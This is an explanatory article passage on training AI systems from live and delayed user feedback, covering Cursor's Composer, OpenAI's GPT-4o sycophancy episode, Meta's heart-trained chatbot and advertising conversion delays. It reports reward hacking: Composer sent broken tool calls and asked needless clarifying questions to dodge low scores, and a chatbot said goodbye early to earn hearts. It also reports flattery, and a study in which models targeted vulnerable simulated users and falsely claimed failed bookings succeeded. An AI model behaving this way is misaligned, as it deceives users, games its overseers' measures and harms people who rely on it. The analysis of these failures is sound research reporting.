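Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, called the live method "pretty inefficient" on the same podcast. Each training step has to be very large, and the training chips stand idle for long periods because the data must come from the current version of the model. The method also can't turn a bad agent into a good one, because people would stop using a bad agent and Cursor would get no feedback. Cursor therefore first trains the model in simulation to reason and use tools, then adds the live stage, which Dzhulgakov described as "the cherry on top".

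### What the A/B test measured

Cursor checked the method with an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency, the time the user waits | −10.3% |

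All three changes are improvements, but Cursor hasn't published confidence intervals, sample sizes or the length of the test. It also hasn't said whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points, how long an edit must survive to count, or how it recognises a dissatisfied message. On the podcast, Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the test used the same measures that training had rewarded. If it did, the results would be weaker evidence that users were better off.

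Chance is probably not the main worry. If 80% of edits normally stay in the code and the gain is relative, the standard sample-size formula gives about 7,700 edits per version. If 10% of conversations normally contain a dissatisfied follow-up, detecting the smaller change in that measure takes about 147,000 conversations per version. A company that collects billions of tokens in a few hours can probably collect that many of each, even though many of the edits come from the same programmers.

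The gains are also respectable by Cursor's own standards. In 2025, Cursor gave its agents a tool that searches code by meaning instead of exact wording. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that the tool raised the share of code users kept by 0.3%, or 2.6% in large codebases, and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 2.2%. If Cursor measured both tests the same way, live training helped users at least as much as a substantial new feature.

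A more serious problem is that an agent can improve these figures by attempting less. If it makes only the edits it is surest of, a larger share of them will remain in the code, just as Tab's accept rate rose while it made fewer suggestions. Cursor published both numbers for Tab, but its A/B results for Composer don't include how often each version edited any code, even though Composer had at one point learned to avoid editing.

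### Two ways to avoid a bad score

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that the designers didn't want. For example, a model that earns rewards for simple code may split it into needlessly small functions, because the reward is based on the complexity of each function separately. Jackson and colleagues consider the risk greater in live training because a model can exploit errors in how the editor collects data and how Cursor converts it into a signal, as well as in the reward formula itself.

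Composer's first reward hack exploited how Cursor filtered its training data. The agent reads files and runs commands through *tool calls*, which have to follow a set format. Cursor originally threw out every example that contained an invalid call, presumably because such calls looked like technical faults. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, which let it avoid the negative reward.

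Broken calls could take up a growing share of Composer's attempts at hard tasks, even though discarded examples have no effect on the weights. Attempts with working calls often failed, so training made them less likely, but nothing made broken calls less likely. Composer could cause a broken call itself, unlike a container crash in simulated training, so the missing examples were mainly the ones it would have failed. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

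In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a lower score for an edit the user disliked by not writing the code. Some of these questions were useful, since real requests are often ambiguous and Cursor wants the agent to check before making changes the user may not want. But asking users to repeat what they have already explained doesn't help them.

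Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An agent that maximises this reward will ask a question whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Tab's reward has the same form, with zero for making no suggestion. This works well for Tab because a developer who gets no suggestion goes on typing, but a developer who asks Composer for a change and gets a question still needs the change. Under the example reward, the agent would still edit when its chance of success was above 50%. Cursor's actual reward had what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk, which they don't explain further, and the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward so that the editing rate became stable, but it hasn't published the new formula.

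### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder for a model to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and will object if they don't get it. Their objections can alert developers to the problem.

Their examples only partly support this. For the clarifying questions, they cite the monitoring as evidence. Some users were probably annoyed, but their annoyance didn't correct the reward, or the editing rate would have recovered by itself. They don't say how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls. They also argue that a higher reward must mean a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture it, so the argument assumes the problem doesn't occur.

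Engineers can also catch hacks without any users. During simulated training of Composer 2, Cursor noticed that the model was leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described more elaborate tricks in simulated tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the definition of a deleted function. Cursor's automated monitoring tools caught this. Close monitoring therefore seems to matter at least as much for catching hacks as having real users.

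Real users supply evidence that a simulation lacks. If training doesn't already reward edits for staying in the code, and the reward rises while people delete more of the agent's code, something is wrong with the reward. Cassano also said on the podcast that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that they try tricks in the simulated one to get a higher reward. Live training removes this problem because the environment is real.

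But training can use only the problems that users notice and report in time. The invoicing code that failed on the night of the clock change would have counted as a successful edit all winter. Users also have to put up with each hack until someone fixes it, whereas a hack in simulation wastes only computing time.

### Why few products can copy this

Cursor's greatest advantage is its volume. Tab receives as many requests as the imaginary support company's daily number of conversations in just over two seconds. Not all of these requests lead to a suggestion, but Cursor gets feedback on almost every suggestion it makes, because the developer either presses the Tab key to accept it or does something else.

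Cursor's users also want much the same thing, code that works and that they don't have to rewrite, so what the model learns from one programmer is likely to help others. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, where coding habits differ from the average. Each version would have less feedback to learn from. An organisation that supplies a thousandth of the traffic would need a thousand times as long to fill a batch of the same size, so its version would have to take most of its skill from the shared model.

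Most feedback also arrives while the version that produced the edit is still current, because users respond within an hour and Cursor releases a new version every five hours. If users took a day to respond, Cursor would have released about five newer versions by then, or would have had to release them less often. Cursor controls both the editor and the model, so it can see whether an edit stays in the code and can release a new version as soon as it passes the tests. A company that sells its model through other firms' products may not be able to do either.

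### Longer tasks and later results

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower as agents take on longer tasks in the background, because users may return only every few hours or less often. They think these less frequent responses will be clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cursor was shortening its training cycle while its engineers looked for stable training settings, but Cassano expects that it will have to lengthen the cycle again as tasks grow.

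More accurate verdicts can make up for some of the lost volume. Suppose that 30% of users' verdicts are wrong today and that only 10% would be wrong for finished tasks. By the formula for randomly flipped answers, Cursor would then need only a quarter as many verdicts. If tasks became four times as long and the number of verdicts fell to a quarter, the two effects would cancel out. If tasks became ten times as long, the gain in accuracy would not make up for the lost verdicts, and each verdict would also cover ten times as much work.

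Cursor doesn't seem to have published results for live training on such tasks. Its technical report on Composer 2 lists better use of longer-term training signals as future work, and the announcement of Composer 2.5 includes no new figures for real-time RL. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A commentator in Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) concluded that the Composer line appeared to be dead, at least for now. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues with the Grok models.

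## Chat assistants trained on thumbs, reactions and follow-up messages

A chat assistant's developer rarely learns how its advice, explanations and company affected the user, whereas Cursor can check whether an edit is still in the code an hour later. The developer mostly has to rely on the user's opinion at the time, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a complaint in a follow-up message. These signals can arrive as quickly as Cursor's, but few users rate replies, and users can approve of a reply that doesn't help them.

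### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

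OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or telling people what they want to hear.

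This can happen even if the primary reward has no faults. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs reward scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. The ranking flips when that weight passes about 43%, and at 60% the flattering answer leads 0.74 to 0.62. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

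The votes may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither of its two accounts includes a test of the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

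Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and no launch evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs votes, which were also used as a reward in training the update.

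In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Who votes

Most users never vote on a chat assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers voted on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of chat assistant users give such feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found heart reactions on about one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot.

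The few votes also come from a self-selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 75.7% of the votes cast by users of Anthropic's assistant Claude were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, but warns that the voters' conversations may differ from typical ones. Among the Google developers, by contrast, follow-up messages with a negative tone outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. The products and users differ, but part of the gap probably comes from the kind of feedback. People who got a bad answer have a reason to write back because they still need a good one, while satisfied people can leave.

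Statisticians call the resulting error *voluntary-response bias*. It occurs when people choose whether to answer and their choice depends on what they would have said. Imagine two versions of a writing assistant, each of which comments on 100,000 short stories. One gives honest criticism and the other flatters:

| | Honest version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80,000 | 50,000 |
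| Share of them who vote | 1% | 4% |
| Thumbs-up votes | 800 | 2,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of them who vote | 3% | 0.5% |
| Thumbs-down votes | 600 | 250 |
| Approval among voters | 57% | 89% |

The honest version satisfies 30,000 more people than the flattering one but loses the vote by 32 percentage points, because many satisfied users don't vote. Users who are satisfied with the honest version go back to revising their stories, while flattered users are more likely to vote. Users who wanted criticism and got flattery leave without voting, so their dissatisfaction isn't recorded.

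The company could correct the result by dividing each group's votes by the share of that group who vote, since 800 divided by 1% gives the 80,000 satisfied users. But it can't work out those shares from the votes. To estimate them, it would have to ask a random sample of users for their opinion and get nearly all of them to answer.

Developers can also infer what users prefer from their behaviour, as search engines have long done. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* investigates mouse movements and eye tracking for this purpose. Such signals can cover people who never rate responses, but behaviour in the study varied greatly between users and depended strongly on the length of the response, so the signals need careful interpretation.

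### Approval now and benefit later

Even if everyone voted, some votes wouldn't reflect the quality of the answer. Suppose a man asks whether to send his boss an angry letter of resignation. The assistant calls the letter brave, and he gives the response a thumbs-up and sends the letter. Three months later he is still looking for work, but his vote still counts as a success in the data. The same problem affects technical questions. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer he doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

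The available evidence on later outcomes concerns whether people come back. Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, which is equivalent to a retention rate of about 42% instead of 40%. A ten-point difference is enormous, since the average share was 0.1%. For thumbs-up votes, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds of staying. Nam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the tone of developers' messages in one month and whether they used the assistant in the next, so tone accounted for about 2% of the variation in use.

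These are correlations, and cheerful people may both leave more hearts and use chatbots for longer. Whether people return is also a poor measure of whether they benefit. For example, the man with the letter may come back every night because the assistant always agrees with him.

### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues used heart reactions to train Meta's chatbot and tested the result on real users. Because so few replies get a heart, they first trained a *reward model*, a second neural network that predicts how likely a reply is to get one. Its training data contained a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, so hearts were about a hundred times as common as in real use. Its input was a reply and up to ten turns of the preceding conversation. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, even excellent ones sent to users who never give hearts.

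The reward model can score any reply, so training doesn't have to wait for the one user in a thousand who reacts. Its predictions also seemed accurate. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of heart reactions in live tests. However, Meta hadn't trained any of those versions directly to get heart reactions, so the result doesn't show that the scores stay accurate once a model learns to raise them.

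For the main experiment, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the best score. A penalty kept it close to the original model. The reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the one for safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts varied. Meta then tested three versions on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
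|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%, but the larger one is very unlikely to be due to chance. That is still only 280 extra hearts per million replies, and the test doesn't show whether the people who left no heart were better or worse off. Helpfulness scores from a separate model trained on expert judgments fell, which suggests that some were worse off.

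The chatbot's goodbyes were a reward hack. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on the heart reward said goodbye repeatedly.

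Most of the remaining improvement was in tone. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model distinguished true answers from false ones poorly, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart when an assistant refuses. Hearts may be a useful guide to how friendly a chatbot should be, but they provide little information about its accuracy.

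Han and colleagues limited the goodbyes by choosing the lower weight. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough, so that a charming goodbye can't make up for a useless answer, as it can in a simple weighted sum. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback might also help. If the chatbot said goodbye to people in the middle of their questions, those replies would probably get fewer hearts, and the retrained model could learn to score them lower. The experiment didn't test this, because it used a fixed reward model instead of the continuous updates of online reinforcement learning.

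### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

Some people may reward replies that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this before the GPT-4o episode in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small chat model on positive and negative ratings from users played by language models. In one scenario, users in a therapy-like conversation wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and rewarded the model for giving it. In another, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, but the user couldn't see the failure.

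Within a few rounds, the model began encouraging the harmful behaviour and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and past behaviour, and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

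The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's results on safety tests but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it instead tried to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

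This experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, if they exist and it can recognise them. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to behave this way. Nobody seems to have repeated it with real users. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes a related problem, in which an agent adapts too closely to the habits of the language model that plays its users. When the simulated users behaved almost identically each time, the agent earned high training rewards but became less robust. More varied users reduced the problem. Some of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues saw may therefore reflect their simulator as well as human weaknesses.

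The GPT-4o episode makes this concern more plausible, but its sycophancy was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. A version that flattered only the most receptive 2% of ChatGPT's users would have affected ten million people a week, and the average ratings might still have looked normal.

### Learning from what users write next

Unlike a thumbs-down, a follow-up message can explain what was wrong with an answer. Such messages are also more common than votes. Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, 13 times the voting rate. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a broader definition of feedback to study WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried the request again with some feedback or clarification, while only 1.25% expressed praise or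 satisfaction.

Praise was an unreliable training signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that some users praised a model for going along with improper requests, or to coax it into breaking its safety rules. Training two small models to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones gave mixed results, and one model got worse on a test of difficult requests.

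Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. They had a stronger model write new answers to requests that had drawn complaints, with or without seeing the complaint, and trained the small models on those answers. On the WildChat data, training on answers written with the complaints in view, rather than without them, raised one small model's score on short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10 but lowered its score on long, detailed requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The other model's score on the detailed requests fell from 51.7 to 31.8.

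Training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes and to follow clear instructions less closely as a result. For example, suppose someone asks for a summary and then complains that it is too long. A model trained to give the shorter version from the start will please other people who say only "summarise this", but may disappoint someone who has asked for 800 words.

Jin and colleagues got better results by having the model revise its unsatisfactory answers in response to the user's feedback, then training it to prefer the revisions. This raised its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers from 32.5% to 52.0%, as judged by another model. Training on revisions made without seeing the feedback still raised the win rate to 46.3%, so the content of the feedback accounted for less than a third of the gain. In a study with ten people, the model trained on revisions that used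 the feedback beat the untrained model 72.6% of the time.

Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original answers, along with other low-quality examples. In their comparison of methods, training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with the filter but only 2.5 points without it. Much of the benefit therefore depended on using an existing model to choose which complaints to train on. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps updating on its own conversations, but they trained only on logged ones.

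Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, need neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. They compare how likely the model was to write each token of its answer before and after reading the user's next message. Suppose a token, given all the text before it, has probability $p_{\text{before}}$ when the model hasn't seen the follow-up message and $p_{\text{after}}$ when it has. The token's value is then

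$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains that the answer should have been one word. With the complaint in the model's context, "YES" is still a likely start, but the rest of the answer becomes less likely. A token whose probability falls from 20% to 5% gets a value of −1.39, and training discourages it, while a token that rises from 20% to 40% gets 0.69 and is encouraged. This also eases credit assignment, because each token gets its own value instead of an equal share of a single reward. When the user just changes the subject, the values are close to zero.

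Training on real conversations produced mostly modest gains. After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model won 51.9% of comparisons on a general test, up from 49.3%, and improved slightly at mathematics and coding. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on the general test but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on the general test and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can already interpret the feedback reliably.

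Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested learning during use, but only with simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed, the model soon adapted. Real people might contradict themselves more often than simulated users, and they make mistakes. If someone insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, this method could make the correct answer less likely next time. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

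### Learning from the code users finally wrote

After a complaint, the developer still doesn't know what a good answer would have been. But a programmer who rejects suggested code usually writes the right version instead. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this finished code to train the code completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy. CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, each making an average of 273 requests a day.

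When CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, Echo records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks what the user puts in the gap until they move to another file or change the surrounding code. Whatever is in the gap then becomes the target. The target may be much longer than a single suggestion should be, so another language model shortens it to the part the user needed first. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and unclear cases.

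Echo then trains the model to produce the target directly. This is supervised learning, so it doesn't need a reward. It also avoids part of the problem of bandit feedback, where a rejection shows only that one suggestion failed, because the finished code shows a suggestion that would have worked. In some examples the target is empty because the model should suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty target for every ten others worked best, and too many made the model overly reluctant to offer suggestions.

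Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a relative increase of 39%. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of 9%. As with Cursor's Tab, the model may have become more selective, or users may have accepted shorter suggestions. For users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

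The five-month figures compare performance at the start and the end, so changes in the users or their projects may explain some of the improvement. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that finished code may be a quick fix instead of a good solution. Users may accept a mediocre suggestion because it is already there, which makes the model's own mistake a target for further training.

The method is harder to extend to chat. Most people who ask for advice never write down the answer they should have received, and many personal questions have no single correct answer. Programming tasks that last days or weeks pose a different problem, according to Dong and colleagues, because it may be unclear which of the model's many suggestions contributed to the finished code.

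## Advertising systems whose sales arrive days after the click

Advertising companies have studied delayed feedback for more than a decade because their income depends on it. A click on an advertisement comes within seconds, but any sale takes hours or days (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, 2017).

Many advertisers pay only for a *conversion*, an agreed action such as a purchase that follows a click. The company that places the advertisements therefore has to estimate the chance of a sale before it bids for space on a web page. If an advertiser pays $20 per sale and a click has a 10% chance of leading to one, the click is worth $2. A model predicts this chance from features such as the campaign and the user's device. Training it is ordinary supervised learning, because the model doesn't choose any actions. But its predictions determine the bids,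 and the bids determine which clicks it can learn from next.

### Labelling yesterday's clicks

Campaigns start and end constantly, so these companies retrain their models daily or more often. To retrain on Tuesday morning, a company has to label Monday's clicks. It can mark the ones that have already led to a sale, but the rest come from both people who will never buy and people who will buy later. If the company labels all the remaining clicks as failures, those from future buyers become *false negatives*.

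Sales often come long after the click. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 30% of sales came within an hour of the click, but half came after more than a day and 13% after more than two weeks.

Suppose 1,000 people click on an advertisement for a sofa on Monday, and 100 of them will eventually buy it. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five days, the share of buyers who still haven't bought after $a$ days is $e^{-a/5}$. After one day this is 82%, so the company sees 18 sales and counts the other 82 buyers as false negatives. It would estimate a sale rate of 1.8% instead of 10% and, if each sale is worth $20, value each click at 36 cents instead of $2. A model trained on a week of clicks, spread evenly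 over the days, would still estimate a sale rate of only 4.6%.

Delay also distorts comparisons between products. If a lamp has a sale rate of 5% and a mean delay of half a day, 4.3% of its clicks will have led to a sale after one day. Based on these figures, the company would rank the lamp above the sofa, although a click on the sofa is twice as likely to end in a sale. Collecting more day-old clicks would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking.

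The error is largest for new campaigns, because all their clicks are recent. It can also perpetuate itself, because a company that underestimates a campaign bids too little for it, shows fewer of its advertisements, and so collects fewer of the sales that would correct the estimate.

### One model for whether, another for when

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle of Criteo added a second model that predicts the delay. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. For a click with features $x$, the chance of an eventual sale is

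$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

If there is a sale, its delay $d$ has the probability density

$$\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)\,d},\qquad \lambda(x)=e^{v\cdot x}$$

Training has to find the weights $w$ and $v$. The mean delay, $1/\lambda(x)$, depends on $x$, so it can be long for sofas and short for lamps.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded data most probable. A click that led to a sale after $d$ days has the likelihood $p\lambda e^{-\lambda d}$. A click that is $a$ days old and hasn't led to a sale has the likelihood

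$$1-p+p\,e^{-\lambda a}$$

Here $1-p$ is the chance that the person will never buy, and $p\,e^{-\lambda a}$ is the chance that the person will buy, but more than $a$ days after the click. Dividing the second term by the sum of the two gives the chance that a click without a sale so far will still lead to one. For the sofa after one day, this is 0.0819/0.9819, or 8.3%. It falls to 3.9% after five days and 0.7% after two weeks. The lack of a sale is therefore weak evidence at first that the person will never buy, and becomes strong evidence as the click ages.

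One way to train the two models is to calculate these chances with the current weights, refit the weights counting each unsold click as that fraction of a sale, and repeat. In the sofa example, counting each of the 982 unsold clicks as 8.3% of a sale adds the missing 82 sales and brings the total to 100. After training, the company needs only the model that predicts whether a sale will come.

A low sale rate and a long delay can produce the same number of sales after one day. A product with a sale rate of 2.1% and a mean delay of half a day would have 18 sales from 1,000 clicks by then, the same as the sofa. After five days, the sofa has 63 sales and the other product has 21. The model therefore has to learn about delays from older clicks, and its corrections will be wrong if this week's buyers are slower or faster than last month's.

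Real delays also don't fit an exponential distribution well. Yasui and colleagues found daily cycles that differ between campaigns. In the Criteo data, 30% of sales happen within an hour of the click and 13% happen after more than two weeks. An exponential distribution with half of its sales after the first day would have only 3% in the first hour and almost none after two weeks. Chapelle's model can explain part of this spread because it allows different delays for different clicks.

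It also assumes that a sale can't be undone, which fails when a customer returns the sofa. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) addresses net conversions, which are sales that aren't returned. These involve two delays in a row, from the click to the sale and from the sale to any return.

### Waiting, relabelling and weighting

The simplest remedy is to wait before labelling clicks. Yasui and colleagues report that, in the Criteo data, a company would have to wait at least two weeks to label about 90% of its clicks correctly. It would then have no training data on campaigns less than two weeks old. Yasui and colleagues cite Chapelle's finding that new campaigns accounted for 11.3% of traffic.

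Ktena, Tejani and colleagues (2019) report in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* that delaying model updates by even five minutes could be very damaging at Twitter. Their model predicted clicks on video advertisements. Clicks usually come sooner than sales but can still take up to a day.

Twitter therefore labelled every ad view a failure immediately, and added a second, positive record if a click came later. This keeps the model up to date, but each success appears twice, once under each label. If the sofa company did the same and its traffic stayed steady, each day would bring 1,000 negative records from new clicks and 100 positive ones from older clicks. The apparent sale rate would be 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Dividing that rate by one minus the rate gives the correct 10%.

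The correction doesn't work for a sofa campaign that started yesterday, because only 18 of its 100 positive records have arrived. It is much more useful when most feedback arrives within minutes. In live tests, Ktena and colleagues' methods raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% compared with uncorrected training.

Importance weighting, which can adjust old data for a change in policy, can also correct recent clicks without waiting for the late sales. Yasui and colleagues give each recorded sale the weight

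$$\frac{1}{P(\text{sale already recorded}\mid \text{eventual buyer})}$$

and each click without a sale the weight

$$1-P(\text{sale still to come}\mid \text{no sale so far})$$

For day-old sofa clicks, the 18 sales get a weight of 5.5 and count as about 100, and the 982 clicks without a sale get a weight of 0.917 and count as about 900.

To estimate the weights, Yasui and colleagues pretend that training happened a week earlier and check which sales missing then have since arrived. The method doesn't assume that delays follow a particular distribution. Training on seven datasets took 2.1 hours, compared with about 140 hours for Chapelle's method. But very recent sales get huge weights. A sale within an hour of a sofa click would count about 120 times, so a few early sales that happened by chance could skew the model.

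CyberAgent, the Japanese company where Yasui and colleagues work, tested the method for 14 days on one campaign with about a million impressions. Conversions rose by 31% and spending by 28%. The cost per conversion fell by 2%, which could easily be chance. The corrected model mainly estimated a higher value for clicks than the old model had, so it bid higher and bought more of them. The old model was also easy to beat because it ignored delay.

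### Late sales as a separate source of data

The newest methods compete with models that already correct for delay. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video app Kwai. The system uses each click once, normally an hour later, to update its estimate of the chance of a sale within 30 days. The model multiplies this estimate by the share of buyers who buy within the first hour, and training compares the result with what happened in that hour. The system uses later sales only to learn about delays.

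A simple count of those delays would be misleading when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers buy on the day they click and half buy the next day. Yesterday's clicks came from 100 eventual buyers, and today's came from 300. Today's sales will then include 150 from today's clicks and 50 from yesterday's, so 75% of them are same-day sales, though the true share is 50%. TWICE weights each possible delay by its estimate of how many eventual buyers clicked that long before the sale. Here the weights are 300 for same-day sales and 100 for next-day sales, so a true share of 50% produces the observed 75%.

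Li and colleagues compared TWICE with ten other methods on 60 days of clicks from Criteo and from Kuaishou. They measured how much of the performance lost to delay each method recovered. A model that treats every click without a sale in the first hour as a failure scores 0%, and one given the complete outcomes in advance scores 100%. The comparison included the method from *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, which is a compromise between waiting and relabelling, and MISS, which combines predictions from several waiting periods.

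| Method | Damage repaired, Criteo | Damage repaired, Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|
| Chapelle's delay model | 24% | 5% |
| Importance weighting (Yasui and colleagues) | 43% | 29% |
| Elapsed-time sampling | 54% | 39% |
| MISS | 70% | 69% |
| TWICE | 90% | 90% |

The percentages refer to log loss, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. Li and colleagues work for Kuaishou and ran the other methods themselves, so an independent comparison might show a smaller lead. In the Criteo tests, the other methods improved when they waited 24 hours instead of one hour, because more of their labels were correct. TWICE repaired about 90% of the damage with either wait, so it gained little from the longer one.

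Kuaishou then ran a live test on 10% of its traffic for eight days. Conversions rose by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% (p < 0.01 for both), and the ratio of predicted to actual conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. The old system already used a form of importance weighting, so it probably had much of the benefit of correcting for delay. Kuaishou later deployed TWICE on all its traffic.

The system can update every hour, but evaluating it takes much longer. Li and colleagues counted the results only after every click in the test had had 30 days to produce a sale, so the full results of an eight-day test took more than five weeks.

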